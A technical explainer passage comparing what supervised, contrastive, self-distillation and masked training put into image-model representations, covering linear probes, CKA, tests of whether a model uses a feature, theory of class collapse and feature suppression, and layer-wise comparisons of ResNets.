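# What self-supervised and supervised training put into a model's representations, and how to tell which features the model uses

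## Training with and without labels, and what it means to use a feature

In supervised learning, people supply an answer for every example, such as the word "heron" for a photograph, and training adjusts a neural network until its predictions match those answers. In self-supervised learning, the task comes from the data alone. The network might have to match two altered copies of one photograph or fill in a blanked-out region. Language models and many of the largest image models now start with self-supervised training, because unlabelled text and pictures are plentiful and labels are expensive. Both methods can produce accurate systems, but they reward different things, and two networks can be equally accurate while representing their input quite differently.

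An image network is a stack of layers. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and near the end the network has reduced the picture to a single list of numbers. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, that list has 2,048 numbers. The list is the network's *representation* of the photograph, and the part of the network that computes it is the *encoder*. Earlier layers have representations too. A small final part, the *readout*, turns the representation into an answer, often with just a weighted sum. Engineers commonly freeze an encoder's weights, so that they no longer change, and train a new readout for each task.

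A *feature* is any property of the input that a representation can carry, such as fur, the background, or a patient's age. We can picture a representation as a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. Changing one property of a photograph then moves the point in some direction.

### What each kind of training rewards

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. With labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Because the target is only the label, the loss rewards separating classes but not distinguishing two herons that share a label. In the extreme this leads to class collapse, where the differences between examples with the same label disappear. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) make a related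 complaint in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that a label often reduces everything in an image to one concept from a preset list of a few thousand.

Contrastive learning replaces the label with a matching task. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced the best-known version, SimCLR. Their program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two random alterations (augmentations) of each, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. That gives 2N views. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the representation into a shorter list on which the loss operates. For each view the loss compares its similarity to its partner with its similarity to all the other views in the batch:

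loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

s₊ is the similarity between the two views of the same photograph, the sum runs over the partner and all the other views, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Similarity means cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. The general name for this loss is InfoNCE.

Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.0 to two views of other photographs, with a temperature of 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0. The exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00, which add up to 8.27. The partner's share is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that share, about 0.31. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the original similarities give a loss below 0.001, so when the temperature is low, further separating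 pairs that the network already separates well barely reduces the loss.

This is cross-entropy again, with the matching view from the same photograph in place of the class label. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) starts from a supervised objective and derives a loss of nearly the same form, except that the matching pair drops out of part of the denominator. So the two kinds of training differ mostly in what counts as a match, and in SimCLR the augmentations determine that. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They conjecture that a network trained only on crops can match them by colour. This would be an example of feature suppression, in which a network satisfies the loss with an easy feature and doesn't learn a harder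 one. Distorting the colours prevents this shortcut. When they raised the distortion from an eighth of the default strength to full strength, the contrastive network's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

An augmentation trains the network to discard information about the change it makes, but only near the layer where the loss applies. Chen and colleagues added random quarter-turn rotations to the training, then fitted a small network to predict the rotation. It was correct 25.6% of the time from the output of the projection head, where chance is 25%, and 67.6% of the time from the encoder's representation, one step earlier. Engineers remove the head after training, so the representation they use still contains much of the information that the loss trained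 the network to discard.

Self-distillation does not compare an image with other images. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, process different crops of one image. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a long list of slots that have no preset meaning, and training lowers the cross-entropy between the student's distribution and the teacher's. The loss updates only the student's weights, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of them. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image, so DINO makes two opposing adjustments to the teacher's output. Subtracting a running average keeps any one slot from dominating, and sharpening the distribution keeps it from becoming uniform.

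Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the network to reconstruct it. Language models such as BERT do this with words. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does it with images. Its method, MAE, hides 75% of an image's patches, passes the rest through the encoder, and has a small decoder predict the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. Because MAE doesn't require the network to represent two altered copies of an image the same way, it works tolerably well without augmentation, whereas SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet drops by 28 percentage points when cropping is the only augmentation left. A pixel loss would probably preserve more of the colour and position information that a contrastive loss discards, but this is a guess until someone measures what the representations contain.

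Current encoders combine these methods. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta whose loss adds DINO's whole-image matching to a masked objective on patches, with learned descriptions as the target instead of pixels. The training is called self-supervised because this loss needs no labels, but people's choices still shaped the data. The team began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, used clustering to select a balanced set of 1.689 billion, added images that resembled those in chosen reference datasets, and devoted a tenth of training to ImageNet images without their labels.

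It is simplest to treat image-text training as a third category, separate from supervised and self-supervised training. It rewards whatever in a picture helps to pick out its caption. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, using one encoder for the pictures and another for the text. In a batch of N pairs, the loss raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, that means more than a billion false pairs. SigLIP, a later model of this kind, uses a sigmoid loss instead. CLIP's loss is contrastive, but the training signal comes from text that people wrote for their own purposes, without a list of classes in mind. Radford and colleagues note that four earlier papers described similar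 methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively.

### Linear probes and CKA

To find out whether a representation carries a feature, researchers fit a linear probe, a method proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They keep the network's weights fixed and train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a property from the representation h at some layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, the error of probes predicting the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

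That fall comes from rearranging information, since no layer can add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked. A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read a feature, so a poor score does not show that the feature is absent. With MAE, a linear probe reaches 73.5% on ImageNet, and retraining just the last block of the network raises that to 81.0%. He et al. also found that MoCo v3, a contrastive method, beats MAE under a linear probe but does worse than MAE once one or more blocks are retrained. A good score, in turn, does not show that training produced the feature. Alain and Bengio found that probe error on handwritten digits dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network with random weights. An auditor who wants to attribute a feature to training should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

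Probes need somebody to name a feature first. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole representations without that. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. One runs the same images through both networks and makes, for each network, a table of how similar every image is to every other. After centring, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. If X and Y hold the two representations, one row per image and each column shifted to average zero, the linear version is

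CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In words: how strongly the numbers in one representation vary together with those in the other, divided by how strongly each varies with itself. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it as a whole leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, chose this linear version to compare a supervised network with a contrastive one.

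Because CKA is sensitive to stretching, it can be high even when one network represents a feature that the other lacks, provided that feature is small in scale. Take four images that cover every combination of two bird classes and two backgrounds. One network represents each image by its class alone, as +1 or −1, and another represents it by class and background, each as +1 or −1. Their CKA is 0.71. If the second network represents the background as ±0.1 instead, CKA rises above 0.999, and with ±3 it drops to 0.11. In all three cases, a suitably scaled linear probe could read the background perfectly from the second network but not from the first.

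Other distortions come from the data. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise lowers the score for otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that duplicated features also change it. The usual estimate can also be too high when there are few images, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased correction.

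### Encoded and used

A feature is *encoded* if some probe can read it from the representation. The model *uses* the feature if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's output. The size of that output change is the model's *reliance* on the feature. Neither probes nor CKA measure reliance. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. The probe is a separately trained classifier, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may pick up a correlate of its target, such as how common a word is when the target is its part of speech.

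The two-number representation makes the difference concrete. Let the first number be the class (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and the second the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). A linear readout multiplies these by its weights w, adds them up, and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. Three possible readouts give these results:

| Image | Representation | w = (1, 0) | w = (1, 0.5) | w = (1, 2) |
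|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

Every column has the same representation, so the background is encoded equally well in each. The readout with weights (1, 0) does not use the background, but with weights (1, 2) the background outweighs the bird when the two conflict.

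To state the general rule, let v be the direction in which the representation moves when only the feature changes; for the background, v is (0, 1). Moving the representation a distance t along v changes a linear readout by t times w·v, where w·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. The readout relies on the feature only if w·v is not zero. In the table, w·v is 0, 0.5 and 2. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) proves a slightly broader result: for a linear readout, measures of reliance based on gradients, deletion and swapping are all zero exactly when w·v is zero, provided the inputs vary along v. For a nonlinear readout, the gradient replaces w and can differ from image to image. It may be zero at one point even though a larger step along v changes the answer.

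Taking v from a probe's weights can easily give the wrong direction. Suppose the encoder stores (class + background, background), so that a change of background moves both numbers equally and v points along (1, 1). The ideal background probe uses only the second number, with weights (0, 1). A readout with weights (1, −1) outputs the class alone, so w·v is zero, but its product with the probe's weights is −1, which would wrongly imply that it depends on the background. A readout with weights (1, 0) does depend on the background, but its product with the probe's weights is zero. Fel and colleagues recommend using the difference of means instead, which is the average representation with the feature minus the average without it, with other factors controlled. They computed it from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and it worked better than the probes they tried for reducing a bird classifier's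 reliance on the background.

### Ways to test use

Swapping the feature in the input follows the definition most closely. For example, a researcher can paste the same bird onto a lake and into a forest and compare the outputs. Fel and colleagues built their test set this way, with 256 birds on two backgrounds each. The test can go wrong if the edit changes something else, such as the bird's outline or the light on it. Some features can't be edited cleanly at all. For instance, nobody can make the patient in an X-ray look ten years older without changing anything besides age. Recording only the final label can also hide the feature's effect. With weights (1, 0.5), the swap lowers a waterbird's score from 1.5 to 0.5, but the label doesn't change.

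*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a model's representation and measures how the model's predictions change. If the property is encoded along a single direction v of length one, this means replacing the representation h with h − (h·v)v. Often one direction is not enough, so the method fits a linear probe, projects out the direction it finds, and repeats. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) uses this method to test whether a language model's encoding of singular and plural affects its predictions.

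Removing a feature can leave some of it behind. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, an erasure method aimed at linear probes, to the background at layer 9 of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. A refitted linear probe at that layer scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the background looked almost gone. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could read the background again. If such a removal had no effect on the model's performance, that would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the background. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) counts a removal as complete only if a separate validation probe gives every value of the feature equal probability. Removal can also damage other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) warns that when the removed feature is correlated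 with the task label, removal may damage features that the task needs. The resulting drop in accuracy then looks like reliance on the removed feature.

Subject to these cautions, removal experiments have shown that the features a model encodes can differ from those it uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, under instructions to answer factual statements falsely. They split its internal activity into 16,384 units with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a few active units out of many. They then ranked the units twice, by their weight in a probe for true and false and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 units in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared units flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing units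 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random units flipped 1%. When the ranking and the test used separate halves of the data, the gap between shared and probe-only units narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The evidence that shared units have a larger effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much larger it is, and the probe-only units do have some effect.

The simplest test uses only the model's answers. It measures accuracy on examples where the feature and the label disagree, such as waterbirds on land, and reports the accuracy of the worst subgroup as worst-group accuracy. In the table, the weights (1, 2) get 100% accuracy on matching backgrounds and 0% on the others. The weights (1, 0.5) get 100% on both, although they rely on the background. They fail only on harder pictures. For example, if the encoder places a half-hidden waterbird at 0.4 on the class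 axis, its score on land is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the answer is wrong. Low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, since the birds in that group may simply be harder to recognise. The test also finds only the features for which somebody thought to collect counterexamples.

### Why the distinction matters for safety

In a training set where every waterbird appears on water, all three readouts in the table are right every time. Cross-entropy even favours a readout that uses both numbers over the correct one, which uses the class alone. For a fixed overall size of the weights, using both gives larger scores on the matching examples, and so a lower loss. An ordinary held-out test from the same source has the same matching pictures, so it cannot reveal the problem. The errors appear later, when the model is shown a waterbird on a lawn, or when a hospital changes its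 scanner. Fel and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a résumé screener, which may well represent an applicant's gender but should not base its score on it. Success on a benchmark does not show whether a model only represents a feature or also uses it.

Siméoni and colleagues present DINOv3 as a single frozen encoder for many tasks. Sharing an encoder saves a great deal of computing, but it also means that products from unrelated companies can have the same blind spot, because no readout can separate two things that the encoder has merged. Encoders also affect later models through the training data they help select. The DINOv3 team used DINOv2 to cluster its training images, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP models. Models trained on that collection therefore partly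 reflect which captions CLIP scored as a good fit. An audit of the encoder can find what it encodes and what it has lost, but whether a particular product relies on the background depends on that product's own w.

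## Which features each loss keeps in a simple model

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) works out in advance which features a small model will keep or lose when trained with and without labels. Nobody can yet do this for a large encoder. In the small model, training with labels tends to discard differences within a class, which is called class collapse. Training without labels can discard the information that distinguishes the classes, which is called feature suppression.

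### The model and its two losses

Each input is a sum of four parts:

x = yφ₁v₁ + (sφ₂ + μ)v₂ + ρφₖvₖ + noise

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are orthogonal unit vectors. In the paper's example, y is the class (+1 for a dog, −1 for a cat), s is the subclass (+1 for a fluffy animal, −1 for one that isn't), and ρ is an irrelevant feature such as the background (+1 for grass, −1 for forest). Each input contains one of K − 2 irrelevant features, chosen at random. All the signs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The φs are the strengths of the features, and μ, zero by default, is the average level of the subclass feature. The noise has length σ and a random direction, drawn from so many that two inputs almost never share one. An augmentation redraws only the noise.

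The encoder is linear, f(x) = Wx + b, with p outputs. When only the subclass changes, the representation moves along Wv₂. If Wv₂ is zero, the representation doesn't move, so no probe can recover the subclass from it.

Both losses have the same form, known as the spectral contrastive loss:

loss = −2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

E is an average over the training set, x⁻ is any training view, and x⁺ is a match for x. The match is an augmented copy of the same original input in the unsupervised loss, and a view of any input with the same class label in the supervised loss. "Supervised" here means contrastive training with labels, not the usual cross-entropy.

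A short calculation with one output explains most of the results. Suppose the output depends on a single feature, and let a be the output's average squared value, which is the squared weight times the feature's variance. The second term of the loss is then a². If matching inputs always have the same feature value, the first term is −2a, and the total, a² − 2a, reaches its minimum of −1 at a = 1. If they have the same value only half the time, the products of their outputs average to zero, so the total is just a², which is lowest at a = 0.

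The unsupervised loss rewards all features alike because two copies of one input share every feature. Two dogs share their class but match in fluffiness only half the time, so the supervised loss rewards the class and penalises the subclass. The bias b behaves like one more feature, a constant with variance 1 that all inputs share. Since the features are independent, the contributions of different outputs add up.

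### Class collapse

Every solution that minimizes the supervised loss is collapsed on the training set. The loss is lowest when the representations of any two training inputs have a dot product of 2 if the inputs share a class and 0 if they don't. Each representation's dot product with itself is also 2, so the squared distance between the representations of two training dogs is 2 + 2 − 2·2 = 0, and all the training dogs share one representation.

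The same need not happen on new data. Xue and colleagues prove that some encoders reach the minimum loss and still represent the subclass of new inputs, so that a linear classifier can read it almost perfectly (theorem 4.3). Such an encoder can respond to fluffiness and then cancel the response in each training view, using the noise direction unique to that view. A new photograph has its noise in some other direction, so the response to fluffiness remains.

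This cancellation requires very large weights. For N training views, a response of size one to the subclass requires a total squared weight of 1 + Nφ₂²/σ². With 5,000 views and φ₂ = σ = 1, that is 5,001, compared with 1 without the cancellation. The minimum-norm minimiser, the one with the smallest total squared weight, therefore leaves the subclass out. Theorem 4.4 states that with high probability its Wv₂ is exactly zero, so no linear classifier predicts the subclass better than chance on new data.

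Training does not necessarily end up at this minimiser. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is known to favour simple solutions, and Xue and colleagues conjecture that this bias causes the collapse. But they prove that, early in training, gradient descent from small starting weights learns the subclass if μ is not zero and 1 + μ² > φ₁² (theorem 4.5). The weights first grow along the strongest direction in the class averages. When animals are somewhat fluffy on average, that direction contains some of v₂, so the encoder also responds to differences along v₂.

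In their simulation, with all strengths and μ equal to 1, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The two groups within each class later merged. No one has yet proved that gradient descent must unlearn the subclass.

The same rise and fall occurs in a real network. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories that form 20 broader groups of five. They used only the group labels for training. Linear-probe accuracy on the 100 categories rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped. In their final comparison, the supervised network scored 26.1% on the 100 categories. Identifying every group correctly and choosing at random among its five categories would give 20%, so the network had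 lost most of the finer distinctions.

### Feature suppression

The unsupervised loss falls by 1 for each output that carries a feature, whichever feature it is. Counting the constant, there are K + 1 candidates for p outputs. If p is K or less, at least one candidate must be left out, and the loss does not determine which.

The size of the weights breaks the tie. To reach a = 1, a feature needs a squared weight of one divided by its variance, so features with a large variance are cheap. The variances are

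1, φ₁², φ₂², φ₃²/(K−2), …, φ_K²/(K−2)

for the constant, the class, the subclass and the irrelevant features. The division by K − 2 is there because each irrelevant feature appears in only one input out of K − 2. Theorem 5.1 assumes that p ≤ K and that φ₁² is not among the p largest numbers in this list. Then, with high probability, some minimisers of the loss encode the class, but the minimum-norm minimiser has Wv₁ = 0.

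With K = 4 and p = 4, there are two irrelevant features and four outputs. The first feature could be grass or forest, for animals outdoors, and the second could be sofa or carpet, for animals indoors.

| Feature | Strength | Variance | Squared weight needed | Supervised loss | Unsupervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 1 | 1.00 | kept | kept |
| Dog or cat | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.56 | kept | lost |
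| Fluffy or not | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | lost | kept |
| Grass or forest | 1.3 | 0.845 | 1.18 | lost | kept |
| Sofa or carpet | 1.2 | 0.72 | 1.39 | lost | kept |

The last two columns are for the minimum-norm minimisers, and the weights do not account for the noise. Without labels, the encoder keeps both backgrounds and cannot tell a dog from a cat. Its total squared weight is 4.57. Encoding the class in place of the sofa would give the same loss with a total of 4.75. This difference is small, and lowering the strength of the sofa feature to 1.0 reduces its variance to 0.5 and makes the encoder keep the class. The encoder would also keep the class if it had a fifth output, because it would then have room for every feature.

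More outputs don't always prevent suppression, because augmentations can also cause it. Theorem 5.4 assumes so many irrelevant features (more than on the order of the square of the number of inputs) that almost certainly every input has its own. It also assumes that the augmentation randomly perturbs the class and subclass features, changes the noise only weakly, and leaves the irrelevant feature intact. The minimum-norm minimiser then has Wv₁ = 0 with high probability, however many outputs there are. The perturbation can be tiny, as long as its variance isn't zero. If the irrelevant feature is a photograph's background, for example, the background alone identifies the photograph, and any response to the perturbed coordinates would only push two augmented copies of it apart. The proof shows that the minimiser drops the subclass as well as the class, so training without labels doesn't automatically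 preserve features that training with labels would erase.

### Competing features in images

Experiments showing the effect in images preceded the theory. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built datasets in which two features compete. In one of them, every picture contained two handwritten digits, one fixed at 20 × 20 pixels and the other between 20 × 20 and 80 × 80. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2 and then fitted linear probes. When the digits were the same size, the probe for the fixed-size digit was 98.7% accurate. When the other digit was 80 × 80, accuracy fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. With a temperature of 0.05, it fell only to 39.9%. The supervised network stayed at 99% throughout. SimCLR still reached about 99% with eight digits of equal size in a picture, so the number of objects did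 not cause the drop.

For another dataset, they copied a handwritten digit onto nine fixed places in each ImageNet photograph. As they used more distinct digits, SimCLR's representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained on the ImageNet labels lost hardly any accuracy in predicting them. The simple model predicts this for the labelled feature, but the result doesn't show how much the supervised network still encoded about the digits.

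The third test is the closest to theorem 5.4. Chen, Luo and Li added channels to each image that held a random number in binary, the same at every pixel and in both augmented copies. A few bits were enough to ruin the representation of the digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ten bits give 1,024 different codes, about as many as there are images in a typical batch, so the network can match most copies by the code alone. The batch would have to double in size to offset each extra bit. Preliminary tests with BYOL, a method that doesn't push different images apart, gave a similar result. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was affected much less. Watermarks, which are less artificial than random bits, have the same effect. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that when each image in CIFAR-10, a ten-category set of small photographs, has its own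 watermark in a corner, SimCLR's loss quickly drops to zero. Training then does little to teach the network about the animals and vehicles.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved a result similar to the spectral one for InfoNCE with unlimited negative examples. If the features are independent and evenly spread over a sphere, then for any one of them, an encoder that discards it and an encoder that distinguishes all its values can both reach the minimum loss. They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to capture colour better and shape and texture worse. Raising the temperature favoured colour, and lowering it favoured shape and texture. Selecting the encoder with the lowest training loss could therefore favour one that captures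 a shortcut feature, such as colour, at the expense of other features.

The remedy was to change the loss so that it treats the matching pair as slightly less similar than it is and the other pairs as slightly more similar. The network then has to find further differences. This improved all three features at once, although on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 81.1%.

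Xue and colleagues tested their proposed remedy, a larger representation, on CIFAR-10 images with two random bits added. When they widened a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 filters in its first block, with the later blocks in proportion, accuracy at telling vehicles from animals rose from 86.7% to 97.7%, and accuracy on the ten categories rose from 34.4% to 76.7%. Making only the last block 16 times wider raised accuracy on the ten categories from 34.4% to 58.1%. This second result is better evidence for the theorem, because widening the whole network also makes it more capable in general. It also suggests that part of the gain from widening the whole network had other causes.

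*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that maximises the spread between images relative to the spread between copies of one image. In a single run of a simulation with two informative coordinates and sixteen uninformative ones, a classifier on the resulting representation was 85.3% accurate, compared with 58.0% for SimCLR and 50% for guessing. In a test on 24 leukaemia patients, the new method classified 18 correctly and SimCLR classified 16. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that learn to locate sounds in video, where the dominant source suppresses the weaker one.

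### Training on both losses

If each loss discards something the other keeps, one can try combining them into a joint loss equal to β times the supervised loss plus 1 − β times the unsupervised one. With one output, both parts give a² − 2a for the class, so the minimum is −1, as before. For any other feature except the constant, only the unsupervised part includes the −2a term, so the joint loss is a² − 2(1−β)a. Its minimum is −(1−β)², or −0.25 at β = 0.5.

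So the constant and the class take the first two outputs, regardless of their variance, and the remaining p − 2 go to the features with the largest variance. In the table above, the encoder would now keep the class, the subclass and the grass, and lose the sofa. Theorem 6.1 states that for any fixed β between 0 and 1, the minimum-norm minimiser of the joint loss encodes both the class and the subclass, provided that the subclass is strong enough to get one of the remaining places. (The theorem's printed condition on φ₁ is slightly too weak to guarantee that the unsupervised loss would have suppressed the class. The numbers in the table satisfy the stricter condition of theorem 5.1.)

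Xue and colleagues compared the three losses on CIFAR-100 with one random bit added, where both failures can occur together:

| Loss | Accuracy on 100 categories | Accuracy on 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Unsupervised | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Joint, β = 0.8 | 35.7% | 63.9% |

The ordering is as predicted. The differences are much smaller than in the linear model, where a feature is either there or gone.

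Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object that the spectral loss is rarely used in practice and that such analyses depend on strict assumptions about the data. They worked out the case of InfoNCE without assuming a data distribution. Let α be the weight of the self-supervised part, m the number of classes and τ the temperature. With many examples per class, collapse on the training set is avoided exactly when

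α > m / (m − 1 + exp(m / ((m−1)τ)))

For ten classes, the threshold is 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9, 0.55 at 0.5, and below 0.001 at the common setting of 0.1. A little self-supervision is therefore enough at low temperatures but not at high ones, whereas in the linear model any fixed share is enough. The result treats the representations as points that can move freely, so it doesn't cover new inputs, which is where theorems 4.3 and 4.4 differ.

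Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 and measured linear-probe accuracy on eleven other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone and 69.1% with the two weighted equally. The purely supervised network had almost no variation within classes at the output of its projection head (0.014 out of a maximum of 1), but its encoder, which feeds the head, transferred nearly as well as the best mixture. As with the rotations in SimCLR, the encoder may still contain information that the head discards. The linear model has no head, so it probably overstates how much is lost from the encoder, which is the part people reuse.

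### What this means for an audit

Suppose s records a person's sex instead of fluffiness, and y is an unrelated label. In the supervised minimum-norm solution, a probe for sex performs at chance, and no product built on the frozen encoder can base its answers on sex. In the unsupervised solution, information about sex may well remain. An auditor can then find it with a simple probe, but for the same reason a product's readout can use it, even if nobody intended it to.

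An auditor should fit and test the probe on data that the encoder was not trained on, because a representation can collapse on the training set and still encode the subclass for new inputs. The auditor should also probe the exact version of the encoder that will be released, because a supervised network may encode subclasses at epoch 200 that it would lose by epoch 1,000.

Wu and colleagues call a feature suppressed when it can't be read out linearly. In a deep network, a product with a nonlinear readout could still use such a feature.

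The least trustworthy assumption is that the class y and fluffiness s are independent. Suppose instead that 90% of dogs and 10% of cats are fluffy, so that the correlation between y and s is 0.8. Suppose also that some animals are hard to recognise, which we represent as extra random variation of variance 0.5 in the class coordinate. With both strengths equal to 1, the supervised solution weights the two coordinates in proportion to M⁻¹c, where M is their covariance matrix, with rows (1.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and c = (1, 0.8) holds the average dog's coordinates. These weights are proportional to (0.36, 0.40), so the encoder relies slightly more on fluffiness than on the class, although nobody labelled fluffiness. Without the extra variation, the second weight would be zero. Labels reliably remove an unlabelled property only if it is unrelated to the label, or if the labelled feature is so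 clear that nothing else helps predict the label. We cannot assume either condition holds for a patient's age or the background of a photograph.

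## One network trained with and without labels, layer by layer

The small model has a single linear layer, so it cannot show where in a deep network the labels start to matter. Grigg and colleagues made the first careful layer-by-layer comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, three times with SimCLR and three times with labels, from different random starting weights. They passed the 10,000 test photographs through all six networks and computed the CKA between layers.

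### Where the two networks differ

A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four groups. Each block computes a correction, adds it to the representation it received, and passes the sum to the next block. Grigg and colleagues compared the corrections and the sums between networks trained with and without labels. The corrections were similar in the earliest layers, perhaps because both kinds of training produce the same simple filters for edges, but much less alike deeper in the network. Even so, the sums at matching depths stayed similar until the last group.

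Two networks can add different corrections and still have similar sums if the older content outweighs the corrections. Suppose both networks carry a shared feature with values of ±3, and the latest block adds a new feature with values of ±1, unrelated in the two networks. The CKA between the corrections is 0, but the CKA between the sums is 81/82, or about 0.99. Grigg and colleagues attribute the similarity of neighbouring layers within a single network to how these additions carry earlier content forward. The same process may explain some of the similarity between the two networks, so their blocks could compute different things in the middle layers even though the CKA there is high.

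In the last group the sums diverged too, but linear probes for the ten classes still became more accurate with depth in both networks, right to the end. Grigg and colleagues also computed the CKA between each layer and an ideal representation that contains only the class. It rose with depth in both networks, but in the last group it rose much faster in the supervised one. They then made two altered copies of every test photograph and compared the copies' representations. In the SimCLR network these became more alike with depth, mostly in the last few layers. In the supervised network they became less alike until the last group, where they became slightly more alike.

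The networks also differed in how they were trained. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 epochs with strong crops and colour distortion, and the supervised ones for 300 epochs with only crops and flips. The test photographs were also augmented in the way each network was trained. Part of the divergence may therefore come from the training recipe. The result about altered copies is harder to attribute to the recipe, because the supervised network's copies were only mildly altered and its representations of them still became less similar.

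### Feeding one network's layers into the other

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether one network can work with the other's representation. They took the first ℓ layers of a bottom network B and the remaining layers of a top network A, froze both, and trained a small layer s between them:

stitched(x) = A₍after ℓ₎( s( B₍up to ℓ₎(x) ) )

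The stitching layer applies the same linear map at every position in the image, so it can recombine features but cannot move them between positions. Training adjusts it to lower the classification loss. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus A's error. If the penalty is near zero, A's later layers work about as well with B's early layers as with A's own.

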